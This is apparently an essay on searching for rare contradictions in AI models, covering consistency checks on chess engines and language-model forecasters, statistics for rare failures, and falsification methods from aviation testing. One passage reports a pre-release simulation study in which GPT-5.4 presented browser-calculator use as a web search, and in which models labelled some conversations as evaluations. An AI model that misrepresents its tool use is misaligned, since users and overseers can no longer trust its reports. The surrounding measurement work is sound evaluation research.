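# Searching for Rare Contradictions in Advanced AI Models: Sampling, Optimization and the Failures That Remain

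## What a contradiction proves, and what it means to search for one

A consistency check tests an AI model without requiring the tester to know the right answers. The tester asks the model several related questions and checks whether the answers could all be true at once. If they could not, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong, even though each question may be too hard for any person to settle. Researchers have run such checks on chess engines, language models that forecast world events, and models that make legal judgments. Contradictions may be very rare in a strong model, so the main difficulties are finding them and deciding what to believe when a long search has found none.

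Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays at a superhuman level, rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Its results over many games show that its ratings are good on the whole, but even a grandmaster can't tell whether 0.31 is the right rating for a particular position. A novice can still see that a position without pawns or castling rights keeps its value when the board is rotated by 90 degrees, so Leela should rate both versions the same. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela's ratings for such pairs and found that a small share differed widely.

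The answer to a forecasting question comes late. Until recently, a skilled human forecaster could serve as a rough judge in the meantime, but that is ceasing to work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. So nobody is well placed to grade a model's probability of 0.6 on a question about 2028. Even in 2028, a single yes or no will not show whether 0.6 was the right probability.

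### What a violation proves

Fluri and colleagues give the general form. Let f be the model, let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs (board positions, say, or questions) and let y₁, …, yₙ be the true answers, which nobody needs to know. A check consists of a relation P over inputs and a relation Q over answers, both simple enough for a person to verify, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

For the rotated board, P is "x₂ is x₁ after a quarter turn, with no pawns and no castling" and Q is "the two values are equal". The model violates the check when P holds for the inputs but Q fails for its answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Since the true answers satisfy Q, at least one of the model's answers must then be wrong.

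A contradiction proves that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, but it doesn't show which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election example. A model assigns probability 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote, and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5%. Any win by 5% is also a win by 1%, so these numbers cannot both be right. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts are wrong. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast is correct, and replacing both with their average, 0.45, would make it wrong.

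There is no empirical rule for telling which answer is wrong, either. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for the probability of an event both directly and in pieces, using a hidden cause whose probability the model had to judge from records. Each item had an exact true probability, so Potash could check both answers. Where the two disagreed badly, the piecewise answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A contradiction does set a minimum on the total error, though, because two figures that should be equal can't differ by more than the sum of their errors. A large gap therefore guarantees that at least one of the figures has a large error.

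An event with a forecast of 0.7 may or may not happen, so neither outcome alone proves the forecast wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) address this by requiring Q to hold for every way the questions could turn out, and also for any correct forecast that properly accounts for chance. If a model's forecasts violate Q, no single coherent picture of the world could produce them all.

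Passing a check proves much less than failing one. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using labelled data. In roughly 27% of the tests, the answers passed the check even though the first answer was wrong.

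### Scoring a violation

A yes-or-no verdict is enough for reporting a contradiction, but a search has to know whether one set of answers is worse than another. Testers therefore attach a violation score to each check. Fluri and colleagues used four kinds of check on forecasts, each with a score between 0 and 1:

- Invariance: several wordings A₁, A₂, … of one question should get the same probability. The score is the largest difference |Pr(Aᵢ) − Pr(Aⱼ)| between any two wordings.
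- Negation: the probabilities of an event and of its opposite should add up to 1. The score is |Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))|.
- Monotonicity: some quantities can move in only one direction, as the 100-metre world record can only fall. The model makes forecasts for five years between 2025 and 2040, and the score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is a rank correlation that equals 1 when the forecasts come in the right order and −1 when the order is exactly reversed.
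- Bayes' rule: Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) and Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) are both the probability that A and B happen together, so they should be equal. The score is the square root of the difference between them.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. The negation score is |0.7 − (1 − 0.5)| = 0.2. The forecasts add up to 1.2, but the true probabilities must add up to 1, so the errors total at least 0.2 and at least one forecast is off by 0.1 or more. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong when its score exceeded 0.2, so this one would not qualify.

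The four scores use different scales, which matters when comparing rates across checks. The square root in the Bayes score turns a difference of 0.04 into a score of 0.2. The monotonicity score depends only on order, so a series of five forecasts with two neighbouring years in the wrong order scores 0.05, however large the error. In 2023, GPT-4 produced strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs and 58.8% of Bayes sets. Fluri and colleagues took the high Bayes figure as a sign that more complex checks could keep exposing failures as models improve. That may be right, but the square root probably explains some of the gap between the two rates.

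Paleka and colleagues replaced such separate formulas with one unit, money. Their score is the profit that a trader could lock in, whatever happens, by betting against the model's probabilities in a market with a logarithmic pricing rule. For a forecast p of an event and q of its negation, it works out to

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is about 0.043 for the pair 0.7 and 0.5. They count a check as failed from 0.01 upwards, roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of 1 by 0.1, and the plain negation score treats it as equally bad, but the trader's profit on it is more than five times as large, because the formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

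Even with a single score, the threshold can decide which model looks better. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares negation pairs from Jev, a "typed-decision" model, with pairs from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote out its probabilities. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 1. Jev's sum was off by more than 0.1 on 19.0% of pairs, and Qwen's on 11.9%. Yet Qwen's average violation was about twice as large, 0.122 against 0.064, because its contradictions, though rarer, were large.

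A search also needs the score to rank sets of answers that pass. Yuan and colleagues penalize a monotonicity violation by the amount of the overlap, 0.10 in the election example, and by zero when the order is right. That works for training, which is their purpose, but every consistent set of answers gets the same score, so an optimizer can't use it to move toward a contradiction. Keeping the sign of the difference solves this. The probability of a 5% win minus the probability of a 1% win is negative when the model is consistent, rises toward zero as the model nears a contradiction, and turns positive when it reaches one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the same approach for simulated aircraft and cars, where the score may be as simple as the distance by which two vehicles miss each other.

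### False alarms and unsteady answers

All of this assumes that P always implies Q. A check that meets this condition is sound, and every violation it finds is a real error. Soundness is easy to lose. For example, a king that could castle can no longer do so once the chessboard is reflected from left to right, because it is then on the wrong file. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran this reflection test on six language models and removed castling rights from the reflected board in 349 of 500 pairs. They kept only pairs that the chess engine Stockfish rated nearly alike, so the two positions in each of those 349 pairs are equivalent only within the engine's tolerance.

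Contradictions are harder to confirm in ordinary language. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 reported violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real. Most of the rest arose because a rewriting step changed the meaning too much or too little, or because a comparison step failed to recognize equivalent answers. Fluri and colleagues preferred strict logical rules and accepted that they would find fewer bugs. They expect that as bugs become rarer, testers may have to loosen the rules and have people or trusted models vet the results.

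The share of faulty question sets a tester can tolerate depends on how rare real contradictions are. Yuan and colleagues used one language model to write sets of related questions and a model as judge to filter them. They then reviewed 50 approved sets of each type and found none faulty. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 5.82%, so we can be 95% confident that the faulty share of each type is below 5.82%. That bound is good enough for training a forecaster but far too loose for finding rare contradictions. If a model truly contradicts itself on one set in 100,000, and one set in 1,000 is faulty, false alarms could outnumber real contradictions by a hundred to one.

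Language models also vary from run to run. If a model returns 0.48 on one run and 0.50 on the next, a gap of that size between its answers to two related questions is weak evidence of a contradiction. Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. They still consider random violations a problem, since when the stakes are high nobody should rely on a model that often contradicts itself by chance. But randomness is a different fault, and averaging several answers reduces it.

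Potash separates the two with a little algebra. Write r for the gap between a model's direct answer and its piecewise answer, in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). For item i in wording k,

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the lasting contradiction and eᵢₖ is noise. Three wordings per item let Potash estimate the noise variance σ² from the spread within items. Potash then averages the three gaps for each item, squares the result, takes the mean over items and subtracts σ²/3, the noise that survives the averaging. The square root of what is left measures the lasting part. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and similar noise. The lasting part was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that reached zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Re-asking would help with GLM and do much less for Gemini. One caution is that Potash's noise includes the effect of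 rewording, which an invariance check would itself count as a violation.

The distinction matters more when an optimizer is used. A search for the highest score will favour sets on which the model's answers happened to vary, so the obvious safeguard is to rerun each set it finds.

### What a search is for, and what a trial costs

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people often lump together as testing. Here, x is a whole set of inputs that satisfies P, and p(x) is the probability of drawing that set.

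1. Falsification: find any x on which the model's answers break Q.
2. Most-likely failure: among all such x, find the one with the largest p(x).
3. Failure rate: find the total probability, under p, of all the x on which the answers break Q.

Falsification is the only task that doesn't need an input distribution. Most search methods perform this task, and their hit rates can be mistaken for failure rates. A search that tries 10,000 sets and finds 300 violations has a hit rate of 3%, but the failure rate might still be one in a million, because the search focused on sets where violations seemed likely.

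Searches also differ in how much of the model they can use. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box method also uses gradients (how the output shifts with small changes to the input), activations inside the network or attention weights, which govern how much each part of the input counts. Outsiders are usually limited to black-box methods because, as Hu and colleagues note, commercial interfaces do not expose gradients. Corso and colleagues add that testers may treat even an open system as a black box when it is too complex to reason about.

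The survey's methods were developed for simulators, where a trial is one run of one scenario. A contradiction takes at least two inputs, none of which is a failure on its own, so the input distribution has to be a distribution over sets. Even with a list of realistic questions, researchers must still choose how to combine them. Paleka and colleagues took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and kept the top 200 for each check. This was to avoid odd combinations such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Potash dropped items whose true probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, because models are consistent almost automatically in those ranges. These choices are sensible, but they change the failure rate. The rate also depends on the check, and across the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues tried,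 the share of violations ranged from 0% to 80%. A failure rate can therefore be interpreted only if the check, the threshold and the distribution are specified.

Testing a set also takes more calls, because the tester has to put each question in a separate call. Otherwise, the model could make its answers match. A negation pair takes two calls and a Bayes set takes four. Potash's test takes 1 + 2K calls for a hidden cause with K possible states, or seven when K is three. The comparison of 95 items took 1,590 prompts per model and cost up to $70. At seven calls per set, a contradiction that occurs once in a million sets would take about seven million calls, on average, to find by chance.

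### Origins in software testing

Software engineers have long called this difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large network nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can run the program in reverse and compare. They called the method metamorphic testing, and engineers now call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the method is attractive because one relation can check any number of automatically generated tests. Meta, NASA and Google have all used it. Fluri and colleagues present their own checks as an instance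 of metamorphic testing, for cases where the truth is beyond human knowledge and not just difficult to obtain.

The software tradition also allows a wider definition. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation over inputs and outputs jointly, and some useful checks need this definition. In one of the chess checks, the tester plays the engine's recommended move and sees whether the rating stays about the same, so the second input depends on the first output. Chen and colleagues likewise chose each new test based on earlier outputs and the bugs they suspected, which is already a kind of search.

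Experts disagree about how best to search. Those who favour random sampling would draw sets from a stated distribution and count the violations, which estimates the rate directly. Engineers who test aircraft and cars would use the violation score to guide an optimizer, because random sampling may never reach a rare failure. Researchers with access to a model's internals argue that gradients and activations help them find weak spots that are slow or impossible to find from outputs alone. Specialists in rare-event statistics want to steer the search toward failures and then correct for that bias, so that they get a probability as well as an example. Others would fit a curve to the scores from ordinary trials and extrapolate to failures that no one has yet observed.

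## The case for random sampling: count violations on a stated distribution

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it will contradict itself in their intended use. Random sampling can estimate that rate, which can't be worked out from a list of known contradictions, however long. The tester states an input distribution, draws n sets from it independently, runs the check on every set and counts the violations. If k sets fail, the estimated failure rate is k/n, which is right on average for any model. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate, so the tester can also give an error bar. The tester doesn't need a good violation score or a theory of where the model is weak.

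A company can also multiply the rate by its expected traffic to estimate how many contradictions will occur. At a rate of one in 100,000, ten million uses would produce about 100. If the check and the distribution stay the same, rates can be compared between two laboratories or between this year's model and last year's.

Methods that hunt for failures don't measure the failure rate on a stated distribution, because their hit rate measures how often the search succeeds. The failure rate also depends on which distribution testers choose. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models give runaway or repetitive answers, and their estimates changed substantially when they changed the distribution of prompts. A defender of random sampling would say that this is why testers should state the distribution.

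### Counting Leela's failures

Fluri and colleagues applied this method to Leela, a chess engine whose large failures are rare. They ran three checks on 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The first mirrored the position so that each side had the other's set-up, which should leave the rating unchanged for the player to move. The second used positions with only one legal move, where playing that move shouldn't change the rating either. The third was the recommended-move check. A fourth check rotated or reflected the board, which requires positions without pawns. Masters seldom reach such positions, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random. For each rating, Leela searched 400 nodes, which are roughly the positions it examines.

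The table shows the share of positions where two ratings that should agree differed by more than each threshold. Leela's scale is 2 points wide.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
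| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The 0.03% for recommended moves is about 120 positions, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value if the positions are independent. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move that let White force mate. By Leela's own estimate, the move cut Black's winning chances from 68% to zero. The rows can't be used to rank the checks, because the first row uses different positions and keeps the largest gap among several rotated and reflected copies, which gives each position more chances to fail.

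Repeating the same count can reveal a trend. Fluri and colleagues reran the recommended-move check after increasing Leela's search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes. The share of gaps above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Across the thresholds, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. On logarithmic axes, the results lie almost on a straight line. If that line continued, reducing the gaps above 0.25 a thousandfold would take very roughly 2,000 times as much search.

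Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another superhuman engine, on the same positions, after adjusting its search until it scored about even with Leela over at least 1,000 games. With its neural network, Stockfish's ratings of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases, against 0.01% for Leela. Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the two engines directly, because they use the rating scale differently. Stockfish gives a full score whenever it predicts a win with high confidence, while Leela reserves that score for a forced checkmate, and this inflates the differences between Stockfish's ratings.

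Using a common set of positions let Fluri and colleagues compare two versions of Stockfish more cleanly. The older version, which uses handwritten rules to evaluate positions, was more consistent than the neural one, but it also searched far more nodes. When they limited it to the same number of nodes, its share of gaps above 0.5 on rotated and reflected boards rose from 0.4% to 6.9%, compared with 1.8% for the neural version. Without the common set, they could easily have attributed the effect of the extra search to the handwritten rules.

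The measured rate also depends on which positions are tested. Hu and colleagues describe two other studies of chess engines. Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found sizeable deviations on every relation they tried. Martin and colleagues used deeper searches and positions from real games, and found Stockfish much more consistent. These results are compatible because they are rates for different inputs and settings.

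### Language models from 2023 to 2026

Language models contradict themselves much more often. In the 2023 forecasting tests by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4's rate of strong violations was 10.9% on negation pairs, 12.5% on paraphrase sets, 16.0% on monotonicity sets and 58.8% on Bayes sets. The older GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four, with rates from 30.8% to 68.6%. The samples were small, so the 95% intervals for GPT-4 are wide, running from about 6% to 16% on the 175 negation pairs and from about 45% to 72% on the 51 Bayes sets.

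The finding that randomness explained less than 20% of strong violations comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo on the paraphrase check, and the share may not hold for GPT-4. In that check, about 6% of sets failed when the model received the same wording four times, against about 30% when the wording changed.

Paleka and colleagues extended the tests to newer models in 2024 and asked whether consistency predicts accuracy. Some checks, especially those on conditional probabilities, had correlations above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, while others were barely predictive. This supports sampling ordinary questions, since the score can also give an early indication of a forecaster's accuracy. Most models answered 500 sets per check, but cost already limited OpenAI's o1-preview to 50.

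By 2025 the results varied widely by task. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to compare every pair of items in a list, for example by date or map position. They then arranged the items in an order that fitted the answers well and counted the answers that contradicted it. On three lists of 20 dated items, the inconsistency score ranged from 1.1% to 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 3.7% to 14.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini. On US cities both models scored about 1% or less, while several small models exceeded 50% on most lists. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because finding the best order is computationally hard and the researchers used an approximation.

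*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested whether models gave consistent probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes, and whether they rated a bitcoin price above $220,000 as no more likely than one above $200,000. Most models did very well on both tests. But both compare probabilities for outcomes of a single event, which makes them easier if the model sees the outcomes side by side.

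Potash used separate calls in October 2026. The direct and piecewise answers of GPT-6.1 Sol differed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Large gaps, above 0.5 in log-odds (about 12 percentage points near the middle of the scale), occurred in 2 of 130 comparisons for GPT-6.1 Sol, 4 for Opus 5.5, and between 16 and 32 for each of the other five models. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 25% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Even if all 130 comparisons were independent, two large gaps would give an interval from about 0.2% to 5.5%, so this sample can't show which of the top two models is better.

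Models that search the web before forecasting do much worse. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions released between May and July 2026. They report the size of violations, not their rate. On negation pairs, the sum of the model's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.22 (a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large differences). The figure was 0.28 for questions from prediction markets and 0.13 for questions built from public datasets. They weighted the two groups equally, although there were 1,344 dataset questions and 243 market questions. Weighting every question equally would have lowered the overall figure to about 0.16.

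Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten runs per question, which cut the squared violations by 42% on checks that require probabilities to add up to 1. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance of independent noise by nine-tenths, so noise probably made up a little under half of the squared violations.

None of these rates is low. At 1.5%, a few hundred random sets will turn up several failures, so finding one doesn't require an optimizer. Random sampling becomes inefficient only when failures are much rarer than this, as they already are for Leela.

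### When the count is zero

If a sample contains no violations, k/n is zero and so is the standard error calculated from it, which would mean that the tester had proved the model perfect. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. One set passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent sets all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

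(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a sample with no violations would occur less than one time in twenty. The approximation is good even for small samples. For the 50 faultless question sets of Yuan and colleagues, it gives 6%, compared with their exact 5.82%. For all 150 sets they reviewed, it gives 2%, compared with 1.98%.

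For Leela's mirroring results, Fluri and colleagues report 0% for gaps above 0.75. They write "<0.01%" for shares that are tiny but not zero, so they evidently saw no gaps that large in 400,000 positions. If the positions are independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 7.5 in a million, but positions from the same game may not be independent.

This result is strong, but it covers only middle-game positions from master games, after move 15 and with at least ten pieces on the board, rated by Leela at 400 nodes. It doesn't cover endgames or the strange positions an adversary might set up. It also depends on the threshold, since the same sample contained gaps above 0.5.

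### What rare failures cost

The same equation gives the number of trials a tester needs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, n must be about 3/p. At a failure rate of one in 10 million, that is about 30 million sets, or 210 million calls with Potash's seven-call sets. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and $18 for the same prompts to Opus 5.5. At those prices, the test would cost roughly $530,000 on Sol and $2.4 million on Opus. A large AI company could afford that for an important check, but few outside testers could.

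Measuring a failure rate also takes many more sets than seeing one failure. With n sets and a failure rate of p, the expected number of failures is np and the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an estimate with a 10% standard error takes about 100 failures. If the failure rate is one in 10 million, that requires about a billion sets. Comparing two models also takes more sets when failures are rarer. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 sets per model. Telling one in 100,000 from two in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million per model.

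Fluri and colleagues call random search inefficient, and they found more of the large failures on rotated boards by using a genetic algorithm instead. Someone who wants a failure rate, not just more examples, can accept that inefficiency.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is the largest trial of this approach on language models. It is useful here because it tests whether a rate measured before release predicts the rate afterwards, although it measures misbehaviour in general rather than contradictions. The researchers drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and replaced the old model's reply with one from the new model. A grading model then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about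 tools. After the release, the same graders checked real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the chosen prompts in 7 of 13. This is good evidence that hard cases are a poor guide to how often failures occur. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate overall as the simulation.

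In one forecast, the simulation badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Williams and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. The standard error covers only random sampling variation, so a tester can report a narrow interval around an estimate that is far from the real rate.

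A tester could adapt the design to contradictions by sampling real users' questions, writing a negation or paraphrase of each, and giving the model both versions in separate calls. Half of every pair would then reflect real use. Another advantage of realistic inputs is that models rarely label them as tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, but almost all conventional tests. Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's traffic, but Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to be useful.

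OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet must be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, which leaves 0.5% for each. To meet that standard, a behaviour has to appear about 20 times on average. In about 700,000 samples, that is a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. The rule of three, which requires only one appearance, would have given about one in 230,000.

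A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. For failures that rare, OpenAI recommends adversarial testing and other targeted searches.

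## The case for black-box optimization: methods from testing aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers have long had to look for failures too rare to find by chance. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the rate of mid-air collisions between jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. If one simulated encounter in a billion ends in a near collision, engineers need billions of simulations to estimate that rate reliably. Simulations can also be slow. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, notes that a simulator for self-driving cars runs at roughly the speed of real traffic, so each trial takes at least several seconds. At five seconds each, a billion trials would take one machine about 158 years.

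Falsification researchers argue that random sampling leaves most of the information from each trial unused. Suppose two simulated encounters end safely, one with the aircraft three miles apart and the other with them 600 feet apart. Neither counts as a failure, but an engineer would want to try variations on the second, because a slightly later turn might have caused a collision. Falsification automates this by scoring each trial on how close it came to failure and using the scores so far to choose the next trial.

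### Temporal-logic robustness

The score has to come from a precise rule. Engineers often write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, which engineers combine with "not", "and" and "or", and with time operators such as "always" and "eventually". Corso and colleagues give the rule against a near mid-air collision, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft in feet:

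always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100).

Robustness turns this yes-or-no rule into a number. Each inequality contributes the margin by which it holds, which is negative if it fails. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. For the aircraft rule, this gives

ρ = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100).

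The formula takes the larger margin at each moment because one safe distance is enough to prevent a near collision. It then takes the smallest result over time because the encounter is only as safe as its worst moment. A positive ρ means that the aircraft obeyed the rule and a negative ρ means that they broke it. Here is an example with three moments from one encounter:

| Time | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger margin |
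|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 6,000 | 40 | 5,500 | −60 | 5,500 |
| 30 s | 2,100 | 110 | 1,600 | 10 | 1,600 |
| 40 s | 300 | 160 | −200 | 60 | 60 |

The robustness is 60. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, explain robustness as how much one could disturb a trajectory before it broke the rule. Here the aircraft could lose up to 60 feet of vertical separation. If they had been only 70 feet apart vertically at 40 seconds, both margins would have been negative and the robustness would have been −30.

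This number can mislead a search. Two aircraft that pass 560 feet apart at the same altitude also have a robustness of 60, but they clear the horizontal limit by only 12%, whereas the pair in the table clears the vertical limit by 60%. Dividing each margin by its limit fixes this case. But Corso and colleagues point out that putting variables on a common scale requires knowing their ranges, and testers may not know them. Robustness can also stay the same when the aircraft get closer together. At 40 seconds, it would be the same whether the horizontal distance was 300 feet or 450 feet, so it can't guide a search toward the smaller distance.

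### Choosing the next trial

In these tests, a disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester can vary, such as the wind or a pilot's commands. A disturbance sequence x specifies the disturbance at each time step. The simulator turns x into a trajectory, and the robustness of that trajectory is the cost c(x). The tester searches for an x with a cost below zero. The main obstacle is that the cost usually has many local minima, which are points where every small change raises the cost even though a failure exists elsewhere.

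Simulated annealing starts with one sequence x and changes it slightly at random. If the new sequence x′ causes a failure, the search stops. Otherwise, it adopts x′ if the score c(x′) is no higher than c(x), and with probability exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))) if it is higher. Accepting some worse sequences lets the search escape from local minima. For example, if a change raises the robustness from 60 feet to 80, the search accepts it 37% of the time when β is 0.05 and almost never when β is 0.5. Testers normally raise β during the search, so that it explores widely at first and then accepts fewer worse sequences. The method assumes that similar inputs have similar scores. Where the score is flat, it accepts every change and so moves at random. It also follows only one sequence at a time, so a run that ends at its first failure doesn't reveal other kinds of failure.

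A genetic algorithm keeps a population of sequences. In each generation it selects the sequences with the best scores, combines pairs of them, and makes random changes to the results. It might join the first 20 seconds of one encounter to the last 20 seconds of another. Combining sequences works best when parts of a good sequence remain useful in a new one. Corso and colleagues note that these algorithms rely largely on rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to converge, but can work well when the space of inputs is very large. A population can begin in several failure regions, but the descendants of one early success often replace the rest. If all the scores are equal, the algorithm has no basis for selecting one sequence over another.

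Bayesian optimization is designed for searches that can run only a limited number of trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of an untried input from nearby inputs, with an uncertainty that grows with distance. The search then tries the input that looks most useful to test, because its predicted score is either low or very uncertain, and refits the model. The model can also allow for noise in the scores. However, it assumes that the score varies smoothly with the input, and Elimelech and colleagues warn that testers often choose such assumptions for ease of computation. Complicated rules can violate these assumptions and make the search much less effective.

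Gaussian processes also work poorly with many dimensions or data points, and disturbance sequences have many dimensions. With only five possible disturbances per second, a 50-second encounter could unfold in about 10³⁵ ways. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which uses a global model to pick promising regions and separate local models to search them. The search moves to another region when the current one stops yielding improvements.

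The cross-entropy method draws a batch of sequences from a probability distribution, keeps the best-scoring share (typically between 1% and 20%), fits the distribution to those, and draws again, so that later batches concentrate where scores are high. Engineers also use it to estimate failure rates, which requires reweighting the draws. When used for search, it relies on a family of distributions that can describe where the failures are. A single bell curve can't describe two separate failure regions, so it may settle on one of them or centre between them, where nothing fails.

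Reinforcement learning builds the sequence of disturbances during the simulation. A program observes the state of the encounter, chooses the next disturbance and receives a reward. Over many simulations, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing disturbances that lead to high rewards. This suits long encounters because the program can react to what the aircraft are doing, whereas the other four methods usually fix the whole sequence in advance. The method assumes that the rewards along the way indicate whether a failure is getting closer. Corso and colleagues caution that it may need many simulations and that training can be brittle.

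*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these methods on a simulated automatic transmission. Each method controlled the throttle and brake and tried to break nine rules, with 20 attempts per rule and up to 200 simulations per attempt. One rule, which has a smooth score, required the car to stay below a certain speed. DDQN, a reinforcement learner, broke it in all 20 attempts, while simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method never did. Another rule required a car that shifts into first gear to stay there for about a second. The cross-entropy method broke this rule in 85% of attempts and DDQN in 10%.

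Akazaki and colleagues think that reinforcement learning did poorly on the gear rule because gears take only discrete values, which makes the score flat. They also found that DDQN favoured extreme throttle and brake settings, which don't break that rule. A second reinforcement learner succeeded in 75% of attempts, so the flat score can't be the whole explanation. The results somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because the researchers tried several time steps and reported the best one for each method. Still, they show that a search method can do very well on one rule and be nearly useless on another for the same machine.

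### Steering toward plausible failures

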